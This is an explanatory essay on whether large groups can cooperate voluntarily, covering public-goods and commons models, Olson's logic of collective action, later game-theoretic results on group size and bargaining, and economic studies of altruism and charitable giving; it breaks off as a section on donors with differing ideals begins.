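# Can large groups cooperate voluntarily? Collective action problems and the historical evidence

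## What is a collective action problem, and what is it said to rule out?

A collective action problem is a situation in which everyone in a group would gain if all contributed, yet each person does better by not contributing. Standard examples involve clean air, national defence, fish stocks and union bargaining. The group may get less of the shared good than its members want, or none, even when they all want it. Various writers have concluded from this that large groups cannot cooperate voluntarily, that a system resting on unselfishness must fail, or that only coercion can supply what people need in common.

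### A fund with 100 members

Suppose 100 people each have 1 euro, which they can keep or put into a common fund. For every euro put in, the fund pays 4 cents to each of the 100 people, whether or not they gave anything. Each contribution therefore produces 4 euros for the group, but the giver gets back only 4 cents and is 96 cents poorer.

Economists call the 4 cents the marginal per capita return, which is the amount each member, including the giver, receives when one member contributes one unit. A fund like this poses a collective action problem when that return is below 1, so the giver loses, and the return multiplied by the number of members is above 1, so the group gains. Here the two figures are 0.04 and 4. If *k* other people give, a person who also gives ends up with 0.04(*k* + 1) − 1 euros, and a person who keeps the euro ends up with 0.04*k*. Keeping the euro therefore leaves a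 person 96 cents better off, however many others give.

| Others who give | Gain or loss from giving (euros) | Gain from keeping (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.96 | 0.00 |
| 24 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| 59 | 1.40 | 2.36 |
| 99 | 3.00 | 3.96 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no one could gain by changing only their own choice. Everyone keeping their euro is a Nash equilibrium, because a lone giver would lose 96 cents. It is the only one, because whenever anyone gives, each giver could gain 96 cents by stopping. Yet if all 100 people give, each is 3 euros better off than if nobody does, and the group's total is as large as it can be.

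Game theorists call this structure a many-person prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* lists three features: each person does better by not contributing, whatever the others do; everyone prefers universal contribution to none; and each person's best outcome is to be the only one who doesn't contribute. Free riding means enjoying a shared benefit without contributing to its cost. If all 100 keep their euros, nobody is free riding, because there is no shared benefit to enjoy, but the group still has a free rider problem.

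In real cases, unlike in the fund, the incentive to hold back often depends on how many others contribute. The same entry gives the example of a police service that millions of people pay for. Each may have an incentive to avoid paying, but if there were no police at all, the same person might find it worthwhile to join a local vigilante group.

### Public goods and common-pool resources

The fund's payout behaves like a public good, a benefit that non-contributors cannot be kept from enjoying and that one person's use does not reduce. Street lighting and lighthouses are the textbook examples. Whether non-payers can be excluded depends partly on technology and cost. Russell Hardin, a political theorist who wrote an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, gives the example of television. A broadcaster cannot easily charge viewers for a signal sent over the air, but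 a cable company can charge its subscribers.

A common-pool resource, such as a pasture or a fishery, is also hard to keep people out of, but use depletes it. Contributing mostly means restraint, such as taking fewer fish or grazing fewer cows. The best-known account of what goes wrong is *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) by the biologist Garrett Hardin, who took the scenario from an 1833 pamphlet by William Forster Lloyd.

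Hardin pictured a pasture open to all and a herdsman deciding whether to add one more animal. The herdsman keeps all the proceeds from selling it, which Hardin scored as nearly +1. The extra animal also wears down the grass, but all the herdsmen share that damage, so the owner bears "only a fraction of −1". His gain is larger than his loss, so he adds the animal, then another. Every other herdsman reasons the same way, and together they ruin the pasture.

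Hardin's numbers are schematic. His argument needs the damage to the whole group to be greater than 1, because damage of exactly 1 would only cancel the owner's gain. If the damage is 4, spread evenly over 100 herdsmen, the owner gains 1, loses 0.04 and comes out 0.96 ahead, while the group as a whole is 3 worse off. A member who keeps a euro out of the fund has exactly the same effect. Unlike the fund, though, the pasture can be depleted. The fund can start afresh the year after nobody contributes, but bare soil may take longer to recover.

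### When people only need assurance

Some failures to act together look like free riding but have a different cause. Two people who agree to meet at "the cathedral" and go to different churches miss each other because they lack information, not because their interests conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore classifies this as a coordination problem.

A related case matters more for large groups. Under a different rule, the fund pays every member 4 euros if all 100 give, but pays nothing and refunds no one if even one person refuses. A member who expects the other 99 to give now does best by giving too, since that brings a gain of 3 euros and refusing brings nothing. A member who expects anyone else to refuse does best by keeping the euro. There are two Nash equilibria, everyone giving and nobody giving. No one is tempted to exploit the others, so the only obstacle to cooperation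 is doubt that everyone else will give.

Game theorists call this an assurance game. *5.2 Co-ordinated contributions*, a text from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, applies the term to tasks that need some critical amount of effort, such as controlling erosion on steep slopes, fighting pests, or guarding inshore fishing grounds against mechanised boats. Believable promises would be enough to secure cooperation in the all-or-nothing fund, but in the original fund, a member who fully believed the other 99 promises would still gain 96 cents by breaking their own.

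### From Hobbes to Olson

Thomas Hobbes made the pessimistic case in *Leviathan* (1651), where he argued that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". He granted that people can see the value of justice and mercy. But partiality, pride and revenge lead them to act against both, and without a power that can punish, each person has to rely on their own strength. Hobbes thought that bees and ants can live together without government partly because their common good is the same as their private good.

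Hobbes also argued by reduction to absurdity. He reasoned that if a great multitude could keep justice without a common power over them, we might as well suppose that all mankind could, and then there would be no government and no need for one. The argument depends heavily on the step from one multitude to all mankind. A critic can accept that humanity as a whole has never kept justice without a common power and still hold that some very large groups have.

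David Hume emphasised group size. In the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, because each knows the other's mind and sees that the project will fail if either doesn't do their part. Hume thought a thousand people could not do the same. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says that they would find it hard to agree on so complicated a plan, and harder to carry it out when each "seeks a pretext to free himself of the trouble and expense". The two neighbours are close to the assurance game, since neither can hope that the work will go on without them, whereas each member of the larger group can.

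The earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry recounts that John Stuart Mill applied similar reasoning to the length of the working day in 1848. All workers might be better off working nine hours instead of ten, but if most stop at nine, each can gain by working a tenth, so Mill's answer was to limit the working day by law.

The economist Mancur Olson (1965) turned these scattered remarks into a general theory in *The Logic of Collective Action*. Olson argued that in large groups "rational, self-interested individuals will not act to achieve their common or group interests", even when they agree unanimously on the goal and on how to reach it. This contradicted a common assumption in the social sciences of the time, that people with a shared interest will act to further it. Olson allowed that small groups may act, though usually less than would be best for them. Large groups may act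 under coercion, or where members get a selective incentive, meaning a reward or penalty that depends on whether the individual contributed.

### Four claims that travel together

A popular version of this circulates online as the saying that if your solution relies on "if everyone would just", you do not have a solution. A commenter in the MetaFilter discussion *One or more of the following may apply to your particular idea* recalled a form of it from a Tumblr post, with the explanation that "Everyone has never just ever before". People who repeat the saying, or cite Olson or Hardin in the same spirit, may be making any of four claims.

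The most modest claim is a warning to designers that no system can rely on everyone being unselfish. People may still contribute to protect a reputation, to get something in return, or because their neighbours do.

The claim that large groups cannot cooperate voluntarily goes much further, because it covers every motive a person might have. It also depends on what "voluntarily" means. On a natural reading, people cooperate voluntarily when they could refuse or leave without facing a penalty that they cannot escape by doing so. A worker who joins a union for its cheap group insurance, a standard illustration of Olson's theory, is then a voluntary member, since the worker would lose only the discount by declining. Olson used the word more narrowly, for action without either coercion or a separate incentive. Someone who quotes Olson to show that only force gets a large group to act leaves out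 the separate incentive.

That last position, that only coercion solves the problem, is a claim about remedies. Hobbes came closest to holding it. Hardin also prescribed coercion, but of a kind that most of the people affected had agreed to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists penalties as one of three general solutions. The others are to change what people are able to do, for instance by fencing the pasture, and to change what they want or what they believe about one another. The boundary between these solutions is debatable, since a fence may need a court to enforce it. One could also be more pessimistic than Hobbes and think that large groups fail to cooperate both voluntarily and under coercion.

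The final claim is that unselfish behaviour cannot be achieved in large groups. This is a claim about what people are like or could become, so a payoff table cannot establish it. Olson accepted that a group of altruists might act in its common interest, but he called the possibility "usually of no practical importance" and offered to support that judgement with evidence.

Hardin argued that if people are asked to have fewer children for the common good, the conscientious will comply more than the rest. The rest will then have a larger share of the next generation's children, and if children take after their parents, by inheritance or upbringing, conscience will become less common. Hardin said that the argument applies equally to any appeal for restraint in a commons. But it works for family size because the selfish act is itself having more children. A herdsman who overgrazes gets more cattle,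 so the argument would apply to him only if having more cattle led to having more descendants or more imitators.

Hardin's second objection to such appeals does not depend on heredity. He argued that a person asked to hold back "in the name of conscience" hears both that others will condemn them if they refuse and that others will privately think them a simpleton if they comply.

### "Everyone" and "enough people"

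The saying about "everyone" is strongest when a single refusal ruins the result, as in the all-or-nothing fund. In the original fund, givers break even when 25 people give and gain when more do. If 60 people give, each of them gains 1.40 euros and each of the 40 free riders gains 2.40. That is unfair, and well short of the 3 euros each would gain if everyone gave, but everyone is still better off than without the fund. Russell Hardin makes the same point about voting in the earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. Asked "What if everybody failed to vote?", one can answer that not everybody does fail to vote, and that democracy may need only some smaller number of voters to survive.

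The problem remains even when there are enough people. Each of the 60 could still gain 96 cents by stopping. They also cannot punish the other 40 by walking away, as one of Hume's neighbours could, without losing their own benefit.

Garrett Hardin thought that the two requirements amount to one. In a later encyclopedia article for Econlib, an online economics library, he wrote that "a single nonangel in the commons spoils the environment for all". In his account, the selfish user first gains an advantage over the others, and then some of them see that they are losing out and begin to grab their share too. The second step is a prediction about how people react to being exploited, and the outcome depends heavily on how much exploitation they will tolerate.

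Suppose that all but one of the fund's members are conditional cooperators, people who contribute only if enough others do. The one selfish member refuses outright. Of the other 99, one will tolerate no refusals, another will tolerate one, another two, and so on. After the first refusal, the least tolerant member stops contributing. That makes two refusals, so the next member stops too, and this continues until nobody contributes. If each of the 99 instead tolerates up to ten refusals, the selfish member still refuses, but the others all keep contributing.

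## Does theory show that large groups cannot cooperate voluntarily?

No theorem shows that large groups in general cannot cooperate voluntarily. Several show it under particular conditions, which often do not hold. The results depend on whether one person's use of the good leaves less for others, what members know about one another, whether anyone may refuse, and how many contributors are needed for success.

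### Olson's formal argument

The model in *The Logic of Collective Action* begins with one member deciding how much of a shared good to buy alone. Let *T* be the amount of the good, *V* its value to the whole group and *C* its total cost. A member who receives a fraction *F* of the group's gain does best to stop at the amount where

*F* × d*V*/d*T* = d*C*/d*T*,

that is, where the member's share of the gain from a little more equals the cost of a little more. The group as a whole does best where d*V*/d*T* = d*C*/d*T*. Since *F* is less than 1, the member stops too early. The member will buy some of the good only if *F* is greater than *C*/*V*, because otherwise the member's share of the benefit doesn't cover the bill.

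Suppose some farms want an embankment against a river. Each metre of height is worth 100 to the farms together (all amounts are in thousands of euros). An embankment *T* metres high costs 20 for the groundwork plus 10*T*². The best height for the farms together is 5 metres, which leaves them 230 better off.

With two equal farms, each gains 50 from each metre of height. One farm acting alone would build to 2.5 metres, paying 82.5 for protection worth 125 to it. The other farm then has no reason to add anything. With four equal farms, each gains only 25 per metre. A farm acting alone would do best to build to 1.25 metres, but that would cost it 35.6 for a benefit of 31.3, so none builds, even though the four together could gain 230 after costs.

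Inequality helps, but it makes the division of the burden less fair. If one estate receives half of the benefit and fifty smallholders share the rest, the estate will build its 2.5 metres and the smallholders will contribute nothing. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and suggested that it might explain why large countries carry a disproportionate share of the costs of NATO and the United Nations.

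Olson sorted groups into three types. In a privileged group, at least one member would gain even from paying the entire cost, as with the two farms. In an intermediate group nobody would, but the members are few enough to notice when one of them stops paying. Each member has to consider that the others may then stop too, so the group may or may not cooperate. In a latent group, nobody notices whether any one member contributes. These are the large groups that Olson thought needed coercion or selective incentives.

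Olson's argument risks circularity. If a latent group is defined as one in which a contribution makes no noticeable difference, it follows from the definition that its members have no reason to contribute. Olson saw this danger and refused to rule out exceptions by definition. He relied instead on an empirical hypothesis, that the goods large groups want cost more than any single member's share of the benefit. He also accepted that noticeability depends partly on arrangements, since an organisation can publish who has paid and who hasn't. But he doubted that this made much difference, and knew of no group that had done more in this direction than improve information. He also limited the theory's scope, saying that its logic could be extended to religious and philanthropic organisations but that he thought it was "not particularly useful" for studying them.

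### Lobbies as by-products

Olson explained large lobbies, an apparent counterexample, as by-products of organisations that do something else. An organisation that only lobbies has no selective incentive to offer, but one that also sells insurance, publishes a journal or controls access to jobs can tie that private benefit to membership and spend part of the dues on lobbying. The benefit must be worth enough to the member to cover both the cost of providing it and the member's contribution to lobbying.

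Olson's main example outside the unions was the American Medical Association. Its local societies helped to defend members against malpractice suits. In a Michigan survey, its *Journal* reached 89 per cent of doctors, and fewer than 30 per cent read any medical literature other than that and a state society's journal. University professors' political association had 66,645 members at the start of 1965 but far less influence than the doctors had. Olson thought this was mainly because separate learned societies published the journals and ran the conferences, so professors could have both without joining the association. He explained business lobbying by the size of industries. Business accounted for 825 of the 1,247 organisations in a register of American lobbies, and Olson argued that most industries contain few enough firms to count as privileged or intermediate groups.

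The by-product theory has a gap that Olson partly acknowledged. In a fully competitive market, a rival could sell the same insurance as a lobbying group without charging for the lobbying, and so take its members. Olson replied that perfect competition is rare. But this means the selective incentive depends on some degree of monopoly, and monopoly can turn a reward into something close to a penalty, because people may join to avoid a loss rather than to gain a benefit. One doctor who founded a cooperative hospital lost his place in the medical society, along with his malpractice insurance and his chance of having colleagues testify for him.

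### Do larger groups do worse?

Olson made two claims about group size that are easy to confuse. The first is that larger groups fall further short of the amount of a collective good that would be best for them. The second is that they get less of the good in absolute terms, and perhaps none.

The embankment example supports both, but only because it divides a fixed benefit among more and more farms. Suppose instead that each new farm brings its own land to protect, also worth 50 per metre. The first farm's calculation doesn't change when others arrive, and it still builds to 2.5 metres. With four such farms, the best height for the group is 10 metres. The shortfall has grown from 2.5 metres to 7.5, but the embankment is no lower than before. Olson mentioned such a case in a footnote and called it "empirically trivial".

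In *Provision of Collective Goods As a Function of Group Size*, the political scientist John Chamberlin (1974) distinguished two effects. The first is an income effect. What others contribute makes each member better off, and a better-off member usually wants more of the good as well as more of everything else. So when others give one more euro, a member cuts their own contribution by less than a euro, and the total rises. The second is a congestion effect, which works against the first if newcomers use up some of what existing members enjoy. Chamberlin concluded that provision rises with group size for goods that sharing doesn't diminish, and falls for goods that it does.

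In a simple case, each member has 100 euros and wants the shared good to receive half the total of their own money and what others have already given.

| Members | Each gives (euros) | Total given (euros) | Best total for the group (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.00 | 50.0 | 50 |
| 2 | 33.33 | 66.7 | 100 |
| 10 | 9.09 | 90.9 | 500 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99.0 | 5,000 |

The total never falls as members join, so Olson's absolute claim is wrong for this good. But the total also never reaches 100 euros, however many people join, while the amount that would be best for the group grows without limit. A group of a hundred gets only 2 per cent of that amount, so it has not solved its problem.

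Chamberlin's result applies to goods that people can share without using them up. In *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (2001), the economists Esteban and Ray found conditions under which larger groups do better even when members have to divide the prize. In their model, groups compete by exerting effort, and a group's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. The result depends on how quickly effort becomes burdensome as a person does more. One hour a week of campaigning may be easy for a person, and the twentieth very hard. A large group can collect many easy first hours, whereas a small group has to ask its members for the harder later ones.

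When a group of 10 and a group of 80 compete for a sum of money that the winners will split equally, their chances depend on how quickly effort becomes more burdensome. If every hour is equally burdensome, the larger group has only a 1 in 9 chance of winning. If doubling a person's effort doubles the burden of the next hour, the groups have equal chances. If doubling effort quadruples that burden, the larger group has a 2 in 3 chance, although each of its members works only a quarter as hard as those in the smaller group. If part of the prize is a good that members can share without loss, a slower rise in burden is enough to favour the larger group.

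Esteban and Ray thought that steeply rising costs were likely to be common, especially among poorer people, who tend to contribute time and cannot easily borrow. But their result covers only a group's chance of winning. When the winners divide the whole prize, each member of a larger group still ends up with less. And because the groups compete, one can have the better chance of winning even though its members all contribute less than would be best for them.

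The model also leaves out any fixed cost of taking part, which Olson had thought important. Suppose the prize is 80 euros and each person must pay a 2-euro bus fare to take part. In the group of 80, even certain victory would bring each member only 1 euro, so nobody shows up. In the group of 10, a win would bring each member 8 euros, which is more than the fare. The economist Paul Pecorino showed with Akram Temimi that small participation costs can restore Olson's result in this way if each member's share of the good shrinks enough as the group grows.

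Olson's claim that larger groups fall further short of what would be best for them has held up well for people who decide separately and care only about their own gains. His claim that larger groups get less of a good, or none of it, is true only for some goods and some kinds of effort.

### What if people can bargain?

In the models so far, each member decides alone. Real groups can talk, and their members might agree to pay for a project that would leave everyone better off. Two results from economic theory give different reasons why this bargaining may fail as groups grow.

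George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite's *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (1990) studies groups whose members know their own valuations but not each other's. For example, suppose street lighting would cost a town 40 euros per household, and each household values it at between 0 and 100 euros, with every figure equally likely. The average value is 50 euros, so in a town of 10,000 households the total value would almost certainly exceed the cost. But each household's figure is known only to that household, and any household may block a plan that it expects to leave it worse off than having no lights.

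A flat charge of 40 euros fails, because about two households in five value the lighting at less than that and would refuse. So the organisers have to charge more to those who value it more, which means asking households what the lighting is worth to them. A household that values it at 80 euros will be tempted to report a lower figure to get a smaller bill. Only the fear that a low report will stop the project might deter it. That fear is reasonable in a street of two or three households, but in a town of 10,000 one report hardly affects the decision, so a household risks almost nothing by understating. To get honest answers, the organisers would have to charge everybody little more than the household with the lowest valuation would pay. That is close to nothing, so they cannot raise 40 euros per household.

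Mailath and Postlewaite proved that as the group grows, the probability that it carries out the project tends to zero, even under the best possible arrangement and even when members can compensate each other with money. The result depends on both the private information and the right to refuse. If the town can tax every household 40 euros, it gets its lights and households gain 10 euros each on average, though a large minority are worse off.

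The theorem also assumes that the project would not be worth its cost if every member turned out to be of the least favourable type, as *Organizing for Collective Action* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) points out. The town's lighting meets this condition, since it would be a waste if every household valued it at zero. But if every household were known to value the lighting at 45 euros or more, a flat charge of 40 would leave them all better off, and none would have reason to refuse, whatever the size of the town. Among projects that benefit a large group, the theorem therefore covers only those with some real losers or near-losers.

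The Coase theorem is the idea that people who can bargain without cost will reach an efficient agreement. In *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, Avinash Dixit and Mancur Olson (2000) considered a case without hidden information. They assumed that those who join the bargaining will reach an efficient agreement, and asked who would join if those who stay out can free ride on it.

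Suppose that a good costs 1.50 euros and is worth 1 euro to each of three neighbours. Any two of them could share the cost and gain. A neighbour who expects exactly one of the others to join should join too, because otherwise the good won't be bought. One who expects both others to join should stay out. If all three reason alike and cannot agree beforehand who will join, the only equilibrium in which anyone joins has each joining with probability one half. The good is then bought half of the time.

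If the group and the cost are both ten times larger, with 30 people and a good that costs 15 euros, at least 16 must join before those who join gain anything. In the corresponding equilibrium, each person joins with a probability of about 7 per cent, and the chance that 16 or more join is less than one in ten billion. The cost per head is the same, but joining is now very unlikely to be decisive, and when it is, the person who joins gains only about 6 cents.

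Such an extreme figure is a reason to be suspicious of the equilibrium. The game has other equilibria, in which exactly 16 particular people join, the rest stay away, and the group always gets its good. None of the 16 wants to leave, because the deal would then collapse. The pessimistic result assumes that people cannot tell who the 16 are meant to be, and that they decide only once, with no chance to try again after seeing that too few have joined. The economists Fuhai Hong and Wooyoung Lim tested the model in a laboratory and found that cooperation failed less than Dixit and Olson predicted.

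### How many contributors does success require?

Many shared projects don't need everyone to take part. The economists Marco Battaglini and Thomas Palfrey studied a group of *n* members that succeeds if at least *m* of them act. Success is worth *v* to every member, whether or not they acted. Each member has a different cost of acting, between 0 and 1, which only that member knows. Battaglini and Palfrey assumed that *v* is less than 1, so for some members acting would cost more than success is worth.

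A member acts only if the cost is below *v* multiplied by the chance of being decisive, which is the chance that exactly *m* − 1 others act. The whole result turns on how fast that chance shrinks:

1. If about *m* people are likely to act, the actual number will vary around *m* by roughly the square root of *m*. The chance that it lands on one exact figure is therefore of the order of 1/√*m*.
2. So only members whose costs are below roughly *v*/√*m* will act. When *m* is large, the fraction of the group with costs that low is itself proportional to 1/√*m*.
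3. Success needs a fraction *m*/*n* to act. The group can reach it only if *m*/*n* is no larger, in order of magnitude, than 1/√*m*.
4. Rearranging, *m* to the power 3/2 can be at most of the order of *n*, so *m* can be at most of the order of *n* to the power 2/3.

Suppose a project needs *m* contributors from a group of *n* people. If *m* grows more slowly than *n*^(2/3) as the group gets larger, there is an equilibrium in which the chance of success approaches certainty without any organisation. If *m* grows faster, nobody contributes once the group exceeds some finite size, so the project always fails. Battaglini and Palfrey proved both results for any distribution of costs that includes some people with costs close to zero. The first result shows only that success is possible, because whenever the project needs more than one person, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody contributes.

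The figure of 2/3 is a growth rate, so it does not set a cutoff for a group of a given size. Although 1,000 to the power 2/3 is 100, the theorem does not imply that a group of 1,000 will succeed only if it needs fewer than 100 people. A project that always needs 1 per cent of the members needs only 10 people out of 1,000, but that requirement grows in proportion to the group, so without organisation a large enough group will fail. A project that needs 2*n*^0.6 people needs about 126 out of 1,000, but that requirement grows more slowly than *n*^(2/3), so the project falls on the successful side. A single group has one *n* and one *m*, and therefore no growth rate. Its prospects depend on how much its members value success and on how their costs are spread.

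### The volunteer-based organisation

An organisation can improve on this without forcing or paying anyone. Battaglini and Palfrey give the example of a community event that needs three people out of ten for an afternoon and is worth 0.5 to each of the ten. Everyone can expect to gain if three names are drawn from a hat, since even a person whose afternoon is worth 1, the highest possible value, gives up only 0.3 on average. But a person whose afternoon is worth more than 0.5 will refuse if their name is drawn. The lottery therefore works only if members can bind themselves beforehand, or if someone can hold them to it.

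What they call a volunteer-based organisation gets round this:

1. It asks every member whether they are willing to act if called on.
2. If fewer than *m* people volunteer, it calls on nobody, and nobody wastes any effort.
3. If *m* or more volunteer, it picks exactly *m* of them at random.

Each person picked knows that exactly *m* − 1 others have also been picked, so the project will fail if anyone picked doesn't turn up. Anyone whose cost is below *v* therefore does best to keep their word. People are also more willing to volunteer, because they know they will never act in vain and may not have to act at all. People are still tempted to free ride by not volunteering, since they can hope that enough others will.

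In one of Battaglini and Palfrey's numerical examples, success is worth 0.8 and the number of people needed is 0.2*n*^0.85, where *n* is the size of the group. This is about 18 people in a group of 200 and about 500 in a group of 10,000. Without an organisation, the chance of success is exactly zero in groups of 200 or more, but with a volunteer-based organisation it is still above 20 per cent in groups of more than 10,000. In the working-paper version, Battaglini and Palfrey (2023) wrote that significant chances of success are achievable with *n* "in the tens of thousands". In the journal article, they more cautiously refer to groups "at least on the order of thousands".

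The one-in-five chance keeps falling as the group grows. Battaglini and Palfrey proved that when *m* grows faster than *n*^(2/3), the chance of success tends to zero under any organisation that relies on honest answers and willing compliance. An organisation that can enforce the lottery succeeds every time, provided that *v* is greater than *m*/*n*. If setting up an organisation also costs each member something, groups above a certain size won't form one. They concluded that very large societies need a government with the power to compel, unless *m* grows slowly enough for the group to succeed without any organisation.

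This result is the best modern support for the claim that large groups need coercion to cooperate, but it is considerably narrower than the popular version of that claim. It covers a single decision by people who will not face the same problem again, so it leaves out everything that repeated dealings make possible. It also describes what happens as the group size *n* goes to infinity, and the chance of success can fall so slowly that this limit is a poor guide to a group of a few thousand.

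Two of the other assumptions matter as much. If every member would rather bear the heaviest burden anyone could face than see the group fail, the lottery needs no enforcement, because everyone picked will want to turn up. An organised group of any size is then certain to succeed, as long as it doesn't need all its members. Splitting up the work can have the same effect. Someone who would refuse to give a day may be willing to give an hour, and if the organisers can divide the task finely enough, everyone will prefer doing their part to letting the group fail. Some jobs don't divide like that, and Battaglini and Palfrey expected economies of scale to set a limit in many cases.

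They also assumed that nobody likes contributing. If a fixed share of the members, however small, would contribute for its own sake, and the number of contributors needed (*m*) grows more slowly than the size of the group (*n*), then a large enough group will have more willing members than it needs. Such a group succeeds in the limit with or without an organisation. If the project always needs a fixed percentage of the members, the willing members are enough only when they make up at least that percentage.

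## Would the problem disappear if everyone were unselfish?

Unselfishness would solve part of the problem, but how much depends on what people care about. In the 100-member fund, moderate concern for the other members is enough to make giving worthwhile. But people who care only about the total amount of a good may each leave it to others to supply, and people with different ideals can fail to cooperate just as egoists do.

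### Three unselfish motives

Some people care about the total benefit, so they count other people's gains as well as their own, though they may weigh their own more heavily. Others give for what economists call warm glow, the satisfaction of having given. Still others give because they think they should do their fair share, whether or not it feels good.

In the fund, a gift of one euro costs the giver 96 cents and brings the other 99 members 3.96 euros between them. Suppose a member values a euro in someone else's pocket at *w* euros of their own. Giving is then worthwhile if 3.96*w* is more than 0.96, so *w* must be above about 0.24. For *n* members and a marginal per capita return of *m*, the break-even weight is

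*w* = (1 − *m*) / (*m*(*n* − 1)).

This standard requires only moderate concern for others. A member with a weight of 0.25 would refuse to hand a euro directly to another member, but would still pay into the fund because it multiplies the gift. The standard also rises little as the group grows. If each euro always produces 4 euros, split among all members, the break-even weight is 0.17 for ten members and stays below 0.25 however large the group. But in a fund with a million members, each gets only four millionths of a euro from a one-euro gift, so the giver has to care about the sum of amounts too small for anyone to notice.

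A member who gives for the warm glow will contribute if the feeling is worth more than 96 cents. The size of the group doesn't affect this decision, and the usefulness of the fund barely does. If the feeling is worth more than a euro, this member would give even to a fund that paid nobody anything.

Whether people who act on principle would solve the problem depends on which principle they follow. In *Why Do People Give?*, Vesterlund describes a "Kantian" rule, under which people give whatever they would most like everyone in the group to give. Universal giving leaves each member of the fund 3 euros better off, so under this rule each of them should give, whatever the others do. The economist Robert Sugden instead proposed a principle of reciprocity, which obliges people to match the smallest contribution that anyone else in their group makes, provided they would want everyone to give at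 least that much. Under this principle, the hundredth member must give if the other 99 do, but if one member refuses, nobody else has to give. A group that follows it therefore faces an assurance game, and may end up with nobody giving even though everyone has kept to the principle.

### How altruists come to free ride

Each euro given to the fund does the same amount of good, however much others give. At most charities, donations do less good as the total grows. The first thousand blankets sent to a disaster zone, for example, matter more than the tenth thousand, so people who care about results have a reason to give less when others give more.

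James Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, studied what happens when people care about their own spending and the total supply of a good, but not about who pays for it. The preferences in Chamberlin's example illustrate the argument. Each person wants the good to receive half the sum of their own money and what others have already given, but incomes are now unequal, rising in even steps to 100 euros.

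1. With these preferences, a person keeps giving until the money they have left equals the total that everyone has given.
2. All givers therefore end up with the same amount to spend on themselves, and give away everything above it.
3. Anyone whose income is below that amount gives nothing.
4. As more people join, the total rises, so the cut-off rises with it and more people fall below it.

| People | Givers | Share who give | Total given (euros) |
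|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 40% | 68.0 |
| 100 | 13 | 13% | 87.3 |
| 1,000 | 44 | 4.4% | 95.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,413 | 0.14% | 99.9 |

A million people who all care a great deal about the good together raise less than 100 euros. If each gave half their income, they would raise 25 million euros and all be better off.

The reason is that each gift mostly replaces someone else's. If an outsider gives 10 euros to the good that the group of 100 supports, the group's members together cut their gifts by 9.29 euros, so the total rises by only 71 cents. In the group of a million, it rises by less than a cent. Andreoni proved that, in general, the share of people who give shrinks towards zero as the number of people in the economy grows.

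The altruism in this model is limited. People want the hungry to eat, but they give no weight to other donors' desire for the same thing. Someone who also counted the satisfaction of a million fellow donors would give far more. The theorem therefore shows a limit on what concern for a cause can achieve, but we can conclude much less from it about people who care about everyone affected.

### Why so many people give anyway

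Andreoni did not think his model described real donors, and he used its predictions as an argument against it. The model predicts that only the richest will give, but almost 70 per cent of households in the United States report giving to charity, according to *Charitable Giving* (Andreoni 2007). Vesterlund cites a higher figure, 90 per cent for 2000, and notes that the share of income people give varies little between income levels.

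It also wrongly predicts that donors will give away almost all of any rise in income. Friedman, in *More on Altruism*, points out that a donor who cared only about a large charity's results would do this, because one person's gifts barely change how much good the next euro does. In the group of 100 above, a giver whose income rises by 10 euros would give away 9.29 euros of it.

*Impure altruism and donations to public goods* (Andreoni, 1990) addresses this by assuming that people also value their own gift for its own sake, so somebody else's gift is no longer a perfect substitute. Suppose each of the million people cares one-fiftieth as much about a given percentage increase in their own gift as about the same percentage increase in their own spending. Each then gives about 2 per cent of their income, and the total rises from 100 euros to about 980,000. Americans also give roughly 2 per cent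 of their disposable income, according to *Charitable Giving* (Andreoni and Payne, 2013). But the million people still raise only about 4 per cent of the 25 million euros they could raise if each gave half their income. Warm glow can therefore explain why most people give something, but not how a group would ever give enough.

Economists have tried to separate the two motives by measuring crowding out, the amount by which private gifts fall when a government taxes people to support the same cause. Gifts should fall by the full amount of the tax if donors care only about results, while the government's grant itself should not affect gifts if donors care only about giving. Vesterlund cites a review of studies of actual giving, most of which found a fall of between 0.5 and 35 cents per dollar. *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis* (Andreoni, 1993) found a fall of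 71.5 per cent in a laboratory game with groups of three.

Ribar and Wilhelm (2002), in *Altruistic and Joy-of-Giving Motivations in Charitable Behavior*, offered a way to reconcile these numbers. As others give more, a donor cares less about what another dollar would achieve, but may enjoy giving it just as much. Under many of the preferences that economists commonly assume, once there are enough donors, only this enjoyment motivates a donor to give an extra dollar. Ribar and Wilhelm also studied 125 international relief and development organisations and found little sign that government funding displaced private gifts.

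However, low crowding out is weak evidence about motives, because donors may not know about the grants. Andreoni's 2007 article also reports that charities do less fundraising after receiving a grant, so gifts may fall because charities ask for fewer of them.

Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017) avoided both difficulties in an experiment reported in *Why Do People Give?*. They paired each of 85 students with a child whose home had been badly damaged by fire, and let the student give part of 40 or 46 dollars towards books for the child. A foundation added a fixed sum, and nobody else gave the child books. When the foundation's gift rose from 4 to 10 dollars and the student's own money fell by the same amount, students cut their gifts by 97 per cent of the increase. When the foundation's gift rose from 28 to 34 dollars, they cut their gifts by 82 per cent of the increase. The fall from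 97 to 82 per cent was in the direction the warm-glow theory predicts, although the statistical evidence for it was modest (*p* = 0.07).

The researchers classified 37 of the students as caring only about the books, 33 as caring about both the books and the act of giving, and 8 as caring only about the act. They estimated that if others had given more than about 62 dollars, warm glow alone would have moved the average student to give more. Most of these students cared about results, but they might appear not to if they were giving to a large charity that had already received millions from others.

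Warm glow is also more of a label than an explanation. Andreoni and Payne say that it may cover sympathy, guilt, a wish for approval or obedience to a norm. Someone who gives away 2 per cent of their income on principle would look the same in the data as someone who gives the same share because they enjoy it.

### When unselfish people want different things

Suppose two donors have 1,000 euros each and intend to give it all away. One cares most about a concert hall and the other about a bird reserve, and neither sees any value in the other's favourite. Both also care about the town's flood defences, but each thinks a euro does one and a half times as much good when spent on their own favourite as on flood defences. The table shows the amount of good done by each donor's own standards, counting a euro spent on flood defences as 1.

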